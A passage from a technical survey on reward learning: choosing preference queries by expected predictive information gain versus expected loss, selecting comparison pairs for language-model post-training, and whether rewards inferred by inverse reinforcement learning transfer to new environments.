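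The bigger pools contained more outliers for the rule to pick, because the distribution has long tails. Half of its points lie within about 1.1 units of the centre, but the farthest of 100 points is typically about 5 units out, and the farthest of 100,000 about 20. The test points came from the same distribution as the pool, so a mismatch between them did not cause the problem. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* cites a similar 2021 finding by Karamcheti and colleagues on answering questions about images. In that study, the same rule did no better than random choice until the researchers removed a substantial part of the pool.

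Removing irrelevant candidates in advance would help only if someone knew which ones were irrelevant. An unusual example may still share important features with common ones, which would make its label useful. The paper's remedy is to measure information about a stated range of predictions rather than about the parameters. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024), this improved on random choice more consistently than the parameter-based rule did. Bickford Smith (2026), in *Intelligent data acquisition using Bayesian principles*, still describes the parameter-based rule as "a liability with big, diverse pools of data".

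These experiments used labels rather than preferences, and the effect should be mild for a reward with four known features. The risk is probably greater when a neural network represents the reward and the system can choose from a large library of generated clips, because many will show behaviour that no sensible policy would produce.

### Units don't matter, but the list of features does

The information gained about the weights does not depend on the units in which the designer expresses them. If the robot records its owner's tolerance for detours in seconds instead of minutes, its uncertainty is 60 times as wide both before and after the answer. Both entropies rise by log 60, so the difference between them stays the same. More generally, the gain equals the entropy of the answer now minus the average entropy it would have if the reward were known, so it depends only on the probabilities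 of the possible answers. Any relabelling of the reward functions that preserves those probabilities also preserves the gain.

The most informative plan depends on the prior. Suppose the robot has worked on gravel before and starts with a variance of 1/5 for the gravel number instead of 1. The most informative plan is then seven queries about grass and three about gravel, which brings both variances down to 1/8. This plan is sensible if the robot's confidence about gravel is justified. Otherwise, the robot asks too few questions about gravel and is overconfident in its estimate.

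It also matters which quantities count as part of the reward. A robot that seeks information about the weights will use some of its queries to learn their overall size, even though that doesn't affect which route is best. Kirsch and colleagues warn about such nuisance parameters, which add to a model's entropy but contribute little to its predictions.

The designer's list of features has the largest effect. Suppose the designer replaces "gravel" with nine kinds of gravel and treats the owner's feelings about each as independent. The most informative plan is now one query for each of the ten numbers to learn. Grass gets one query instead of five, and the expected loss in a grass town rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The owner and the towns haven't changed, but nine-tenths of the questions are now about gravel because the designer described it in more detail. If the list leaves out mud, the robot has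 no uncertainty about mud to reduce, so it will never ask about it.

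## How can a guess about future tasks steer the choice of questions?

A designer rarely knows which town the robot will visit, but may well know that nine in ten towns have lawns. To use this guess as its assumed task distribution, the robot must score each query by how much the answer would help with tasks that are probable but not certain. Some scores measure how much information the answer gives about future choices, while others measure how much it improves the robot's actions. The two kinds of score can lead the robot to ask different questions, even when the guess is exactly right.

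### Information about a future choice

In 1992, David MacKay proposed measuring how much a new observation would reveal, on average, about the values at a fixed list of points where predictions matter. The idea attracted little attention until Kirsch and colleagues revived it in 2021 under the name expected predictive information gain (EPIG). *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* contains the fullest account. For a robot that can question its owner, the calculation has four steps.

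1. Draw a future question t from the assumed task distribution, such as a choice between two routes in a town the robot may visit.
2. Calculate how uncertain the robot is now about what the owner would choose.
3. Calculate how uncertain it would still be, on average, after hearing the answer to the query under consideration.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first, repeat for many values of t, and average the results.

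If y is the answer to query q, y_t is the owner's choice in the future question, and D is the answers so far, the score is

EPIG(q) = E over t of [ H( y_t | D ) − E over y of H( y_t | y, D ) ]

The term in brackets is the information gain about one future choice. The robot calculates how the answer to today's query would change its prediction of that choice, without asking anyone the future question.

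Information about a future choice differs from information about the reward itself, as the earlier example shows, with its two candidate rewards and its choice between a partly grassy route and a paved one 10 units long. Suppose the future task will offer the same two routes. Before the query, the robot gives a 40 per cent chance that the owner will choose the paved route in that task. That chance rises to 77 per cent if the owner picks the paved route now, and otherwise falls to 15 per cent. On average, the answer removes 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the future choice, compared with 0.55 bits about the owner's reward. The first figure is lower because people's choices are noisy, so the owner's answer now is an imperfect guide to what they will choose later.

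In a town without grass, both candidates predict the same choices, so the query provides no information about those choices. If 90 per cent of future towns offer the grassy route and the rest have no grass, the query's EPIG is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 bits.

With more than two candidates, the robot estimates the score by sampling. It draws K reward functions from its posterior and M future questions from the assumed distribution. For each future question, it averages over the sampled rewards to estimate how often each pair of answers would occur together:

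p(y, y_t) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(y | q, wᵢ) p(y_t | t, wᵢ)

The method then compares how often the two answers occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The greater the difference, the more the query reveals. The work for each query grows with M × K, whereas computing information about the parameters takes only K steps when the answers come from a short list. The method doesn't need to retrain the model for every possible answer, a step that made some older methods with the same aim very slow.

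The designer can represent the distribution with a sample of future cases instead of a formula, even if nobody can answer questions about those cases. In the paper's examples, privacy rules or commercial secrecy prevent anyone from labelling the cases of interest, so the system uses those cases only to decide which others to ask about. A robot could use maps of likely towns in the same way.

### How much does the guess need to contain?

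*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* describes a test in which a model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The images available for labelling covered all ten digits equally, and people labelled the other eight "neither". Choosing images by EPIG, with a sample of 1s and 7s as the target images, gave much better accuracy than choosing them for information about the model's parameters. EPIG still did well when the researchers drew the target images from the whole pool instead.

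This suggests that a rough guess can be enough, though the labels in this test probably helped. Every irrelevant digit had the same label, so the model could learn from the answers which distinctions mattered. When a person compares routes, their answers don't show which towns the robot will visit.

*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) applied EPIG to models that make predictions from tables of data. These models need no retraining, so the system can find out what a label would change by adding a row with a hypothetical label to the model's input and reading the new predictions. On 20 datasets, with at most 100 labels each, the method produced the best final models on average. On 15 of the 20, it beat the strongest of the rules that aim to cover a wide variety of cases.

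For roughly the first 40 labels, however, the variety rule performed better. Frey's explanation is that a model with very few labels predicts the target cases badly, so estimates of how a label would change those predictions are unreliable too. A robot that knows almost nothing about its owner may have the same problem. If so, its first few questions should be broad, even if the designer has a good guess about future tasks.

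Frey also tested a simpler rule, which finds the target cases where the model's predictions are least certain and asks for labels on the most similar cases available. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of EPIG, and it used about an eighth of the computation. With one of the two models Frey used, even asking about cases close to randomly chosen targets worked better than random labelling. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing the target cases, and less from calculating information gain exactly.

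*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) applies EPIG to automated science. Using a target distribution declared in advance, it compares EPIG with scores that measure information about which scientific model is right.

### Future tasks one at a time or all together

Joint expected predictive information gain (JEPIG) measures what an answer reveals about a whole sample of future choices taken together. If w is the reward's parameters and y₁ to y_m are the choices in the sample, then

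JEPIG(q) = I( y ; y₁, …, y_m | D ) = I( y ; w | D ) − I( y ; w | y₁, …, y_m, D )

The first term on the right is the ordinary information gain about the reward. The second is the part of that gain that would still be new to someone who already knew all m future choices, so it does not help make them. If a query is unrelated to the future tasks, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

The joint version can fail to reflect how likely each task is. In the grass-and-gravel example, suppose the sample contains nine grass towns and one gravel town. Information about both numbers together is the same as information about the whole reward, so the robot would divide its ten questions evenly. The eight extra grass towns make no difference because they depend on the same number as the first. MacKay considered the joint version in 1992 and dismissed it for a similar reason. In the linear models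 he studied, with equal noise everywhere, it gave the same result as learning all the parameters.

Kirsch and colleagues returned to the joint score, JEPIG, because neural networks behave differently and because the score is easier to approximate when a system must choose many questions at once. The approximation requires training a second model on the first one's predictions for the future cases. In their test on handwritten digits, JEPIG did better than EPIG. They suggest that averaging over single cases, as EPIG does, may favor short-term gains too much when a network has to learn general features first. They also expect neither score to do much better than parameter-based selection when the main difficulty is learning a skill that every task shares. For example, if the robot had to learn how its owner trades time against comfort before any other preference made sense, almost any question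 about that tradeoff would help with every task.

### Why information and loss divide the questions differently

Suppose the grass task has a 90 per cent chance of occurring and the gravel task 10 per cent. After n queries about grass and 10 − n about gravel, the expected loss is

0.9/(1 + n) + 0.1/(11 − n)

This is lowest at n = 8, where it is 0.1 + 0.033 = 0.133. A robot that scored queries by information about the relevant number, weighted by the chance of each task, would instead maximize

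0.9 × ½ log₂(1 + n) + 0.1 × ½ log₂(11 − n)

which is highest when all ten queries concern grass. The last column of the table measures information about a future answer from the owner, including the noise in that answer.

| Queries (grass, gravel) | Expected loss | Information about the relevant number, bits | Information about a noisy future answer, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0.182 | 1.56 | 0.394 |
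| 9, 1 | 0.140 | 1.54 | 0.409 |
| 8, 2 | 0.133 | 1.51 | 0.411 |
| 7, 3 | 0.138 | 1.45 | 0.407 |
| 5, 5 | 0.167 | 1.29 | 0.389 |

Asking only about grass has the highest expected loss in the table. It does worse than the even split, which ignores the guess about the future.

This happens because a logarithm depends on proportional changes. Moving the two gravel queries to grass lowers the grass variance by 18 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.091, and triples the gravel variance from 0.333 to 1. The robot gains 0.14 bits about grass and loses 0.79 bits about gravel. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 0.13 and the loss 0.08, so the move looks worthwhile. In squared error, the same move produces a decrease of 0.020 in a grass town and an increase of 0.667 in a gravel town. After weighting, the decrease is 0.018 and the increase 0.067, so the expected error rises. A robot that uses the logarithm to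 choose questions therefore keeps making small refinements to a number it already knows well, and neglects a rare task in which a large loss remains.

The two scores also lead to a different order of questions. A robot that always picks the query with the largest expected reduction in loss asks about gravel on its fourth and eighth turns. If it instead scored queries by how much information they give about the relevant number, it would not ask about gravel until the thirteenth question, after the budget has run out. With a very large budget, a robot using the information score would ask 10 per cent of its questions about gravel, in proportion to the task's probability. A robot minimizing loss would ask 25 per cent, because the shares are then proportional to the square roots of the probabilities.

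EPIG, as originally defined, measures information about the future answer, so its scores are in the last column, where the 8 and 2 split is best. The noise in that answer has a variance of 1, which adds to the robot's own uncertainty. Improving the grass estimate from 0.111 to 0.091 therefore lowers the total only from 1.111 to 1.091, and the logarithm no longer exaggerates the improvement. This split also has the lowest expected loss, but EPIG selects it only because the noise is large enough. If the noise variance were below about 0.03, EPIG would also assign all ten queries to grass. The robot needs a good estimate of its owner's preference, not a prediction of a noisy reply, so a designer cannot count on the noise to correct the score.

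Maximizing EPIG is equivalent to minimizing the expected logarithmic error of future predictions. When the loss from a mistake can be measured in minutes or money, the designer should use that measure instead.

### Asking until the plausible rewards agree

Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree when evaluated on behaviour typical of the place where the robot will work. The robot doesn't know the owner's true reward, so it draws pairs of rewards from its posterior and treats one in each pair as the true reward. If most pairs agree, the learned reward probably agrees with the owner's too.

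For each possible query, the robot asks how well two rewards would agree, on average, after the owner's answer. Calculated directly, this would require a new posterior for every query and every answer. Bayes' rule avoids the extra work, because the robot can draw one set of rewards from its current posterior and reweight it for each query and answer:

Q* = argmax over Q of Σ over a of E[ P(a | Q, w) P(a | Q, w′) f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(a | Q, w″) ]

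Here Q is a query, a is one of its possible answers, and w, w′ and w″ are independent draws from the current posterior. A pair of rewards has more weight in the sum if the answer was likely under both. The denominator is the overall probability of that answer, which comes from normalizing the weights and then averaging over answers.

The paper uses three versions of f.

- **Predicted answers.** Take a set of choices from the target domain. Two rewards agree if each gives a high probability to the choices that the other considers best.
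- **EPIC distance.** EPIC is a measure of the difference between reward functions, which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. It removes differences that can never change the best policy, such as the overall scale of the reward, and compares what remains.
- **Ranking of behaviour.** Take a set of target-domain trajectories, which are complete pieces of behaviour such as routes. Convert each one's reward into a share of 100 per cent, using the same exponential rule as in Boltzmann rationality. The agreement is higher when the two lists of shares are closer together.

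In the earlier example, the reward for an owner who dislikes grass gives the paved route a share of 79 per cent and the grassy route 21 per cent. The reward for an owner who doesn't mind grass gives them 1 and 99 per cent, so the two rewards are far apart. If the target domain contains only paved routes, both rewards give identical shares, so they count as equivalent and the robot has no reason to ask which is right.

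The designer can also base f on the loss itself by setting it to minus the squared difference between the two rewards' values for the number that matters, averaged over the assumed task distribution. The expected squared difference between two independent draws from a bell curve is twice the curve's variance, so maximizing this agreement minimizes the expected loss. In the grass-and-gravel example, this choice of f gives the best division, 8 and 2.

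Ordinary information gain is a special case, which Ellis and colleagues show by setting f to the logarithm of w's probability after the answer. Because this f does not involve w′, averaging over w′ gives the same quantity as the denominator, and the two cancel. This leaves the expected logarithm of the posterior probability, which is minus the entropy of the posterior. Maximizing it minimizes that entropy, as choosing by information gain does. The proof stretches the definition of f a little, since this version depends on the answers and does not compare w with w′.

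The paper includes a guarantee that choosing queries one at a time comes close to the best possible plan if the expected agreement has diminishing returns, but common scores in this field lack that property.

### Three tests of transfer

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with choosing questions by information gain about the weights. They used three settings in which the questions concerned one domain and the learned reward had to work in another.

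In the first, which was artificial, each piece of behaviour had 15 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of them. In the source domain, every feature followed a standard bell curve. In the target domain, ten of the features instead took values very close to either −1 or +1, with equal probability. Across 50 randomly generated true rewards, both tested versions of the method (predicted answers and ranking) clearly beat information gain, and each version came first on its own measure.

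It is unclear how much of this improvement came from knowing the target domain. The ten altered features still average 0 and have a variance of about 1, so none of the weights becomes more or less important on average. Some of the improvement may come from scoring agreement about behaviour instead of certainty about weights. The comparison did not include a version of the method scored on source-domain behaviour, which would have separated the two effects.

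In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions used a Sawyer arm, but the reward was for use on a Jaco arm, from a different company. The reward was minus the spoon's distance from a goal position, which was the only unknown and had 20 possible values. The test had 100 runs, and all three versions of the method beat information gain on all three measures.

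The third test concerned writing quality. The questions compared comments on r/askvet, a Reddit forum about animal health, and the researchers then used the learned reward to judge comments on r/askphilosophy. The features included readability scores, ratings of emotion and offensiveness, and each comment's relevance to the original post. The researchers generated 50 random sets of weights to represent different opinions about good writing. Both versions they tested again beat information gain.

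This time, though, the version that sought agreement about predicted answers also scored better on the ranking measure than the version designed for that measure. It was behind after the first few queries but later overtook the other version. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because each query was chosen without planning ahead, and the best next question for a given measure may not be part of the best sequence. They also mention that some measures may suit some domains better than others. Either way, choosing queries to optimize a measure doesn't guarantee the best score on it.

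In all of these tests, a program answered the questions. It based its answers on the hidden reward, with noise set so that about 95 per cent of them were consistent with that reward. In the third test, only the comments were real. The method also had samples of behaviour from the correct target domain in every test, so the results show how much a correct guess helps but don't measure the harm from a wrong one.

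### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice on a larger scale. They ask people to judge pairs of responses, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Generating responses costs much less than collecting human judgements, so it makes sense to generate many and ask about only a few pairs.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose the pairs by their effect on the final model. They study direct preference optimization, a method that trains the model on the judgements without a separate reward model. With n comparisons, they prove that the trained model's expected shortfall from the best possible one is roughly proportional to

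(1/n) tr( I Σ⁺ )

The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction of change in the model's parameters, and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse. The matrix I measures how much each direction affects the probabilities of the model's responses, averaged over prompts. The trace, tr, therefore adds up the remaining uncertainty in all directions, each weighted by its importance. This is loss weighting rather than information weighting. If grass has importance 0.9 and gravel 0.1, the formula gives three-quarters of the questions to grass and the rest to gravel, the same shares as minimizing squared error with a large budget.

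Both matrices depend on the best model, which nobody has yet. Han and colleagues use the model from before the judgements instead, and prove that this works nearly as well if the two models are close. In a simulation with 12 features, their choice of pairs made the shortfall 4 to 44 per cent smaller than one earlier design method did, and 58 to 61 per cent smaller than another did. They also trained a small language model on the half their method chose from 160,800 comparisons of assistant responses. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, picked that model's responses more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary half.

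In this method, I is an average over prompts drawn from the assumed task distribution. A developer who expected users to ask mostly legal questions could average over legal prompts and still collect judgements on other topics. The experiment with assistant responses didn't try this, as its test prompts came from the same dataset as its training prompts.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses a similar formula to learn one person's taste in generated content. The designer lists the differences in preference that matter, which here are those between words in the same thematic category. The system then picks comparisons that make its estimates of those differences precise. Planning the questions for a vocabulary of about 5,000 words took around ten minutes on one graphics processor.

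Most work on preference queries still doesn't state a task distribution. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) selects queries for information about the reward model's parameters. According to Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, many methods for language models use D- or G-optimal designs, which aim to improve overall precision or the least certain prediction. They object that these methods ask about pairs whose winner is already clear. Their own rule divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of the difference in reward, so it concentrates on near-ties. It still tries to get every pair in the pool right, however rarely that pair would matter in use. When getting a near-tie wrong adds little regret, as is usually the case, concentrating on near-ties can be a poor use of questions.

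There are two reasons for caution about all these designs. First, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that they often approximate the reward model locally with a simpler one, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. Second, random selection may already produce questions that resemble the future tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection when a strong model generates the candidate responses itself. These responses already resemble what the model will produce in use, so a random pair of them is, in effect, a draw from the task distribution. Scoring questions carefully helps most when the available questions differ from the future tasks, as they do when a robot must ask about one town and work in another.

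### Using what earlier teaching missed

A designer with no useful guess about future tasks may still know what the person has not yet taught. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm first watches demonstrations of a task such as carrying a cup of coffee. People who concentrate on keeping the cup upright may pay little attention to how close it passes to someone. The robot identifies the features that the demonstrations left unclear and discards what it had inferred about them. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. Choosing questions by ordinary information gain then leads it to ask about the unclear features, where it is most uncertain.

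In simulation, this improved the reward of the robot's chosen movements by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected beliefs. Results also improved in a study with 12 people, and improved further when, before each question, the robot named the feature it was unsure about.

In the simulations with only one unclear feature, questions that told people to focus on that feature helped at first, but performance declined as more answers came in. Merker and colleagues explain that answers about a single feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest.

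## When does a learned reward still work in a new environment?

If a reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and distance on grass, a robot that has learned the weights can use them in any town. Many systems have no such list and instead learn a separate reward for every state and action, or train a neural network. They often learn from a person's behaviour in a single environment, and the resulting reward can fit everything the person did there but still lead to bad choices elsewhere.

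### How a wrong reward can fit perfectly

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Going left leads to X and going right leads to Y. Each place has one exit, which ends the trip. The owner wants the robot to go left, but the robot has learned the wrong reward.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left | 1 | 1 |
| Going right | 0 | 2 |
| Leaving X | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving Y | 0 | −2 |

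Under the learned reward, the trip to the left totals 1 + 0 = 1 and the trip to the right totals 2 − 2 = 0. The true totals are also 1 and 0, so the robot correctly goes left. Asking the owner to rate only the first step would expose the error in the learned reward, but watching the owner at this junction or asking which trip they prefer would not.

If we swap the two destinations, so that left leads to Y and right leads to X, the true totals are still 1 and 0. The learned totals become 1 − 2 = −1 for left and 2 + 0 = 2 for right, so the robot goes right, with a regret of 1.

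The learned reward pays 2 in advance for going right and takes it back when the robot leaves Y. Moving reward around in time like this is called potential shaping. The general recipe is to choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s, and to add the following amount to the reward for every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any route, the robot gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every policy. In the example, Φ is 2 at Y and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 1 because later rewards count in full.

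Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) wanted designers to be able to give a learning system hints, such as credit for getting closer to a goal, without changing what it ought to do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. A designer cannot guarantee this for any other addition to the reward without knowing more about the environment.

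The robot's mistake doesn't contradict their theorem, which holds for every environment, because the robot attached the bonus to the action of going right. True potential shaping attaches it to arriving at Y, however the robot gets there. Before the swap, going right meant arriving at Y, so the two bonuses were equivalent. After the swap, the left turn leads to Y, so a bonus for arriving there would give that turn a total of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the robot would still choose correctly.

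Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many rewards of this kind fit a person's behaviour. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour.) The person in their model chooses actions with a little randomness, following the same exponential rule as Boltzmann rationality but applied to long-run value. Suppose the system knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. It can still pick any long-run value v(s) it likes for every state, and exactly one reward function will fit both the behaviour and those values:

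r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ measures how random the choices are, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent ones, so n remain free. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, 100 of the 400 numbers remain free, and more demonstrations on the same grid won't change that.

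### Which differences matter?

Some of these differences are harmless. Amin and colleagues proved that two rewards defined on states lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy equally, because the tasks they study never end, so no policy can collect the extra reward for longer than another.

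The proof of the other direction constructs a task in which the two rewards disagree. Each task can include a known reward of its own, and the proof chooses one that exactly cancels the second reward, so that all policies are equally good under the second reward. Under the first, some state j is still better than some state i, because the two rewards differ by more than a constant. If the robot starts in i and can either stay there or move permanently to j, staying is a mistake under the first reward but harmless under the second.

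The known task reward also makes the scale of the learned reward matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks without a known reward, where the scale makes no difference, just as it made none to the ranking of delivery routes. But suppose that delivering a parcel has a known reward of 5, and that the owner's reward for crossing the lawn to deliver it is −6. The robot should stay off the lawn. If it has learned the owner's preferences at half their true scale, it will put the reward for crossing at −3 and cross.

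Amin and Singh call harmless ambiguity "representational" and the rest "experimental". Nothing can remove representational ambiguity, but observing the person in other, well-chosen environments can remove the experimental kind.

### Why one environment gives no guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a reward learned from behaviour in one environment guarantees in another. They let the reward depend on where the robot ends up, as well as where it starts and what it does. They consider three standard models of the person: one who always acts optimally, one who is Boltzmann-rational, and one who chooses with the kind of randomness Cao and colleagues assume.

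Under all three models, the person's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action. Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes therefore doesn't change the behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. The first theorem covers any model with this property. It shows that if the dynamics change in even one state, the behaviour isn't enough to guarantee that the learned and true rewards have the same optimal policies under the new dynamics.

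A stronger version measures how much two rewards disagree on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, and a reward and its exact opposite are at distance 1. Whatever behaviour the system observes, some of the rewards that fit it are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment, even when the old and new dynamics are almost identical.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a slippery grid. A robot that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three directions work the same way. The table gives two rewards that fit the example.

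| Where the robot lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, going right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 both equal 1. Going left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0, so a person with either reward would behave the same way. On firm ground, where every move succeeds, going right is best under reward A and going left is best under reward B.

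The other pair of theorems concerns the discount factor. If shaping leaves the behaviour unchanged, as it does under all three models, then the behaviour can't guarantee a good policy under a different discount factor. The only condition is that, in at least one state, the robot's actions affect where it goes. The worst-case disagreement is again 1.

For example, suppose a direct route has a true reward of 5 and a route with a stop on the way has a true reward of 0. The learned reward adds 90 for reaching the stop and subtracts 100 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two terms cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a factor of 0.8, they leave 90 − 80 = 10, which is more than the direct route's 5, so the robot takes the detour. If the two terms were ten times as large, lowering the factor to 0.89 would have the same effect.

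How well a system understands the environment it learns from also matters. Skalse and Abate show that a slight mistake about that environment's dynamics, or about how the person discounted the future, can produce a large error in the learned reward. They note that researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

### What a second environment adds

At the junction, watching the owner again after the swap would separate the reward for going left or right from the reward for leaving X or Y. The owner's choices are a little random, so their frequencies show how much better one trip is than the other. Before the swap, the robot learns that going left and leaving X together earns 1 more than going right and leaving Y. After the swap, it learns that going left and leaving Y together earns 1 more than going right and leaving X. Adding the two comparisons shows that going left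 earns 1 more than going right, and subtracting them shows that leaving X and leaving Y earn the same. The learned reward in the table doesn't match the second comparison.

The robot still hasn't learned how much reward the first step of a trip gives compared with the last. This makes no difference at the junction, where every trip includes both steps, but it would matter in a town with a short cut that skipped the last step.

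Cao and colleagues proved more generally that a system can determine the reward up to a constant if it knows the person's policy under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar, leaving the reward ambiguous, if some non-trivial shaping fits the behaviour in both.

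Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. Each environment leaves one free number per state, so two environments leave 2|S|, where |S| is the number of states. The reward for each action in each state must be the same in both environments, which gives one equation per state and action. The test stacks these equations into a matrix, with one row of blocks for each action a:

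[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

I is the identity matrix, and T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments. The system can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is one less than 2|S| because the constant remains undetermined. A similar test applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and it is easier to pass with fewer features.

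Some rewards fail the test however many environments the person acts in. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather or a stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does. If the owner enjoys rain, that adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it never shows in their behaviour. For the same reason, the robot doesn't need to learn this preference unless it can some day affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition under which a reward that fits two environments produces an optimal policy in a third, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

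### How different do the environments have to be?

The rank test assumes that the system knows the person's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading the test can be when the number of demonstrations is limited. Their example has a good state and a bad state. In the first environment, the person's actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, one action in the bad state changes the odds by a small amount, β.

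The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the person's behaviour contains almost no information about which state is good. A system could learn the exact opposite of the true reward, and the person's behaviour would still be nearly optimal under that learned reward. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, that system would tend to leave the good state whenever it got there.

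Principal angles replace this yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. The changes that shaping can make to the reward in one environment form a flat set, like a sheet of paper in a room but with as many dimensions as there are states. From behaviour in that environment, the system can learn which sheet the true reward is on, but not where on the sheet it is. A second environment provides a second sheet, and the true reward lies where the two cross. If they cross at a shallow angle, a small error in the position of either sheet causes a large error in the inferred reward.

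The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one sheet and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. If two environments have the same discount factor, the first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is an invisible change in both. The second angle is zero only if the environments share some other invisible change, so they pass the rank test exactly when the second angle is positive.

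Suppose that in both environments, the person's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward then leads to a policy within ε of optimal in any environment, where

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. If the angle falls from 90 to 10 degrees, the limit on the error becomes about 66 times as large.

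They also prove a result for a reward learned in one environment. The error in a new environment is at most

2 max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) } / η

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the system considers. Similar dynamics make all the angles small, so a reward learned in one place should work reasonably well in places much like it.

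These limits are too loose to certify a particular robot. In the usual version of the model, with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of the multipliers in the two-environment limit is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and don't know whether smaller ones would work.

Their experiment supports the general pattern. They learned a reward from two simulated experts on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. They then tested it in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each action moved the robot in a different direction from before, much like the swapped junction. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle between the experts' environments, and the learned reward then worked better in both new settings.

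### Why both sets of results are true

The impossibility theorems concern behaviour in one environment, whereas the strongest positive results require behaviour in two. The two sets of results also rest on different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Cao, Rolland, Schlaginhaufen and their colleagues assume that it depends only on the state and the action, and that it stays the same when the dynamics change. This rules out the slippery grid, where the average reward for going right changes when the ground becomes firm. If the owner cares where the robot lands, even two environments may not be enough, because each one reveals at most an average over the possible landing places.

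The results for one environment still appear to conflict. Skalse and Abate find that the worst case is as bad as possible even when the dynamics are nearly identical, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that the error is small. The difference comes from the size of the rewards. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores size, so the harmful additions can be enormous compared with the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms.

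In the earlier detour example, where the discount factor changed from 0.9 to 0.89, the learned reward had to subtract 1,000 at the stop to mislead the robot. If every reward is limited to between −10 and 10, it can subtract at most 20. The resulting error is then at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, too little to make the detour look better than a direct route worth 5. A designer who can justify such a limit has good reason to trust a learned reward after a small change, but not after a large one like the swap.

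### Acting on a reward that is still ambiguous

Sometimes a second environment isn't available and the robot has to act anyway. The usual approach is to pick one of the rewards that fit the answers and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that there is no good reason to trust an arbitrary pick, and that it gives no warning of how wrong it might be. They keep the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set, and choose the option whose loss is smallest in the worst case:

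x* = argmin over x of max over r of L(r, x)

Here r ranges over the feasible set, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The lowest worst-case loss among the options measures how uninformative the answers are for the purpose at hand.

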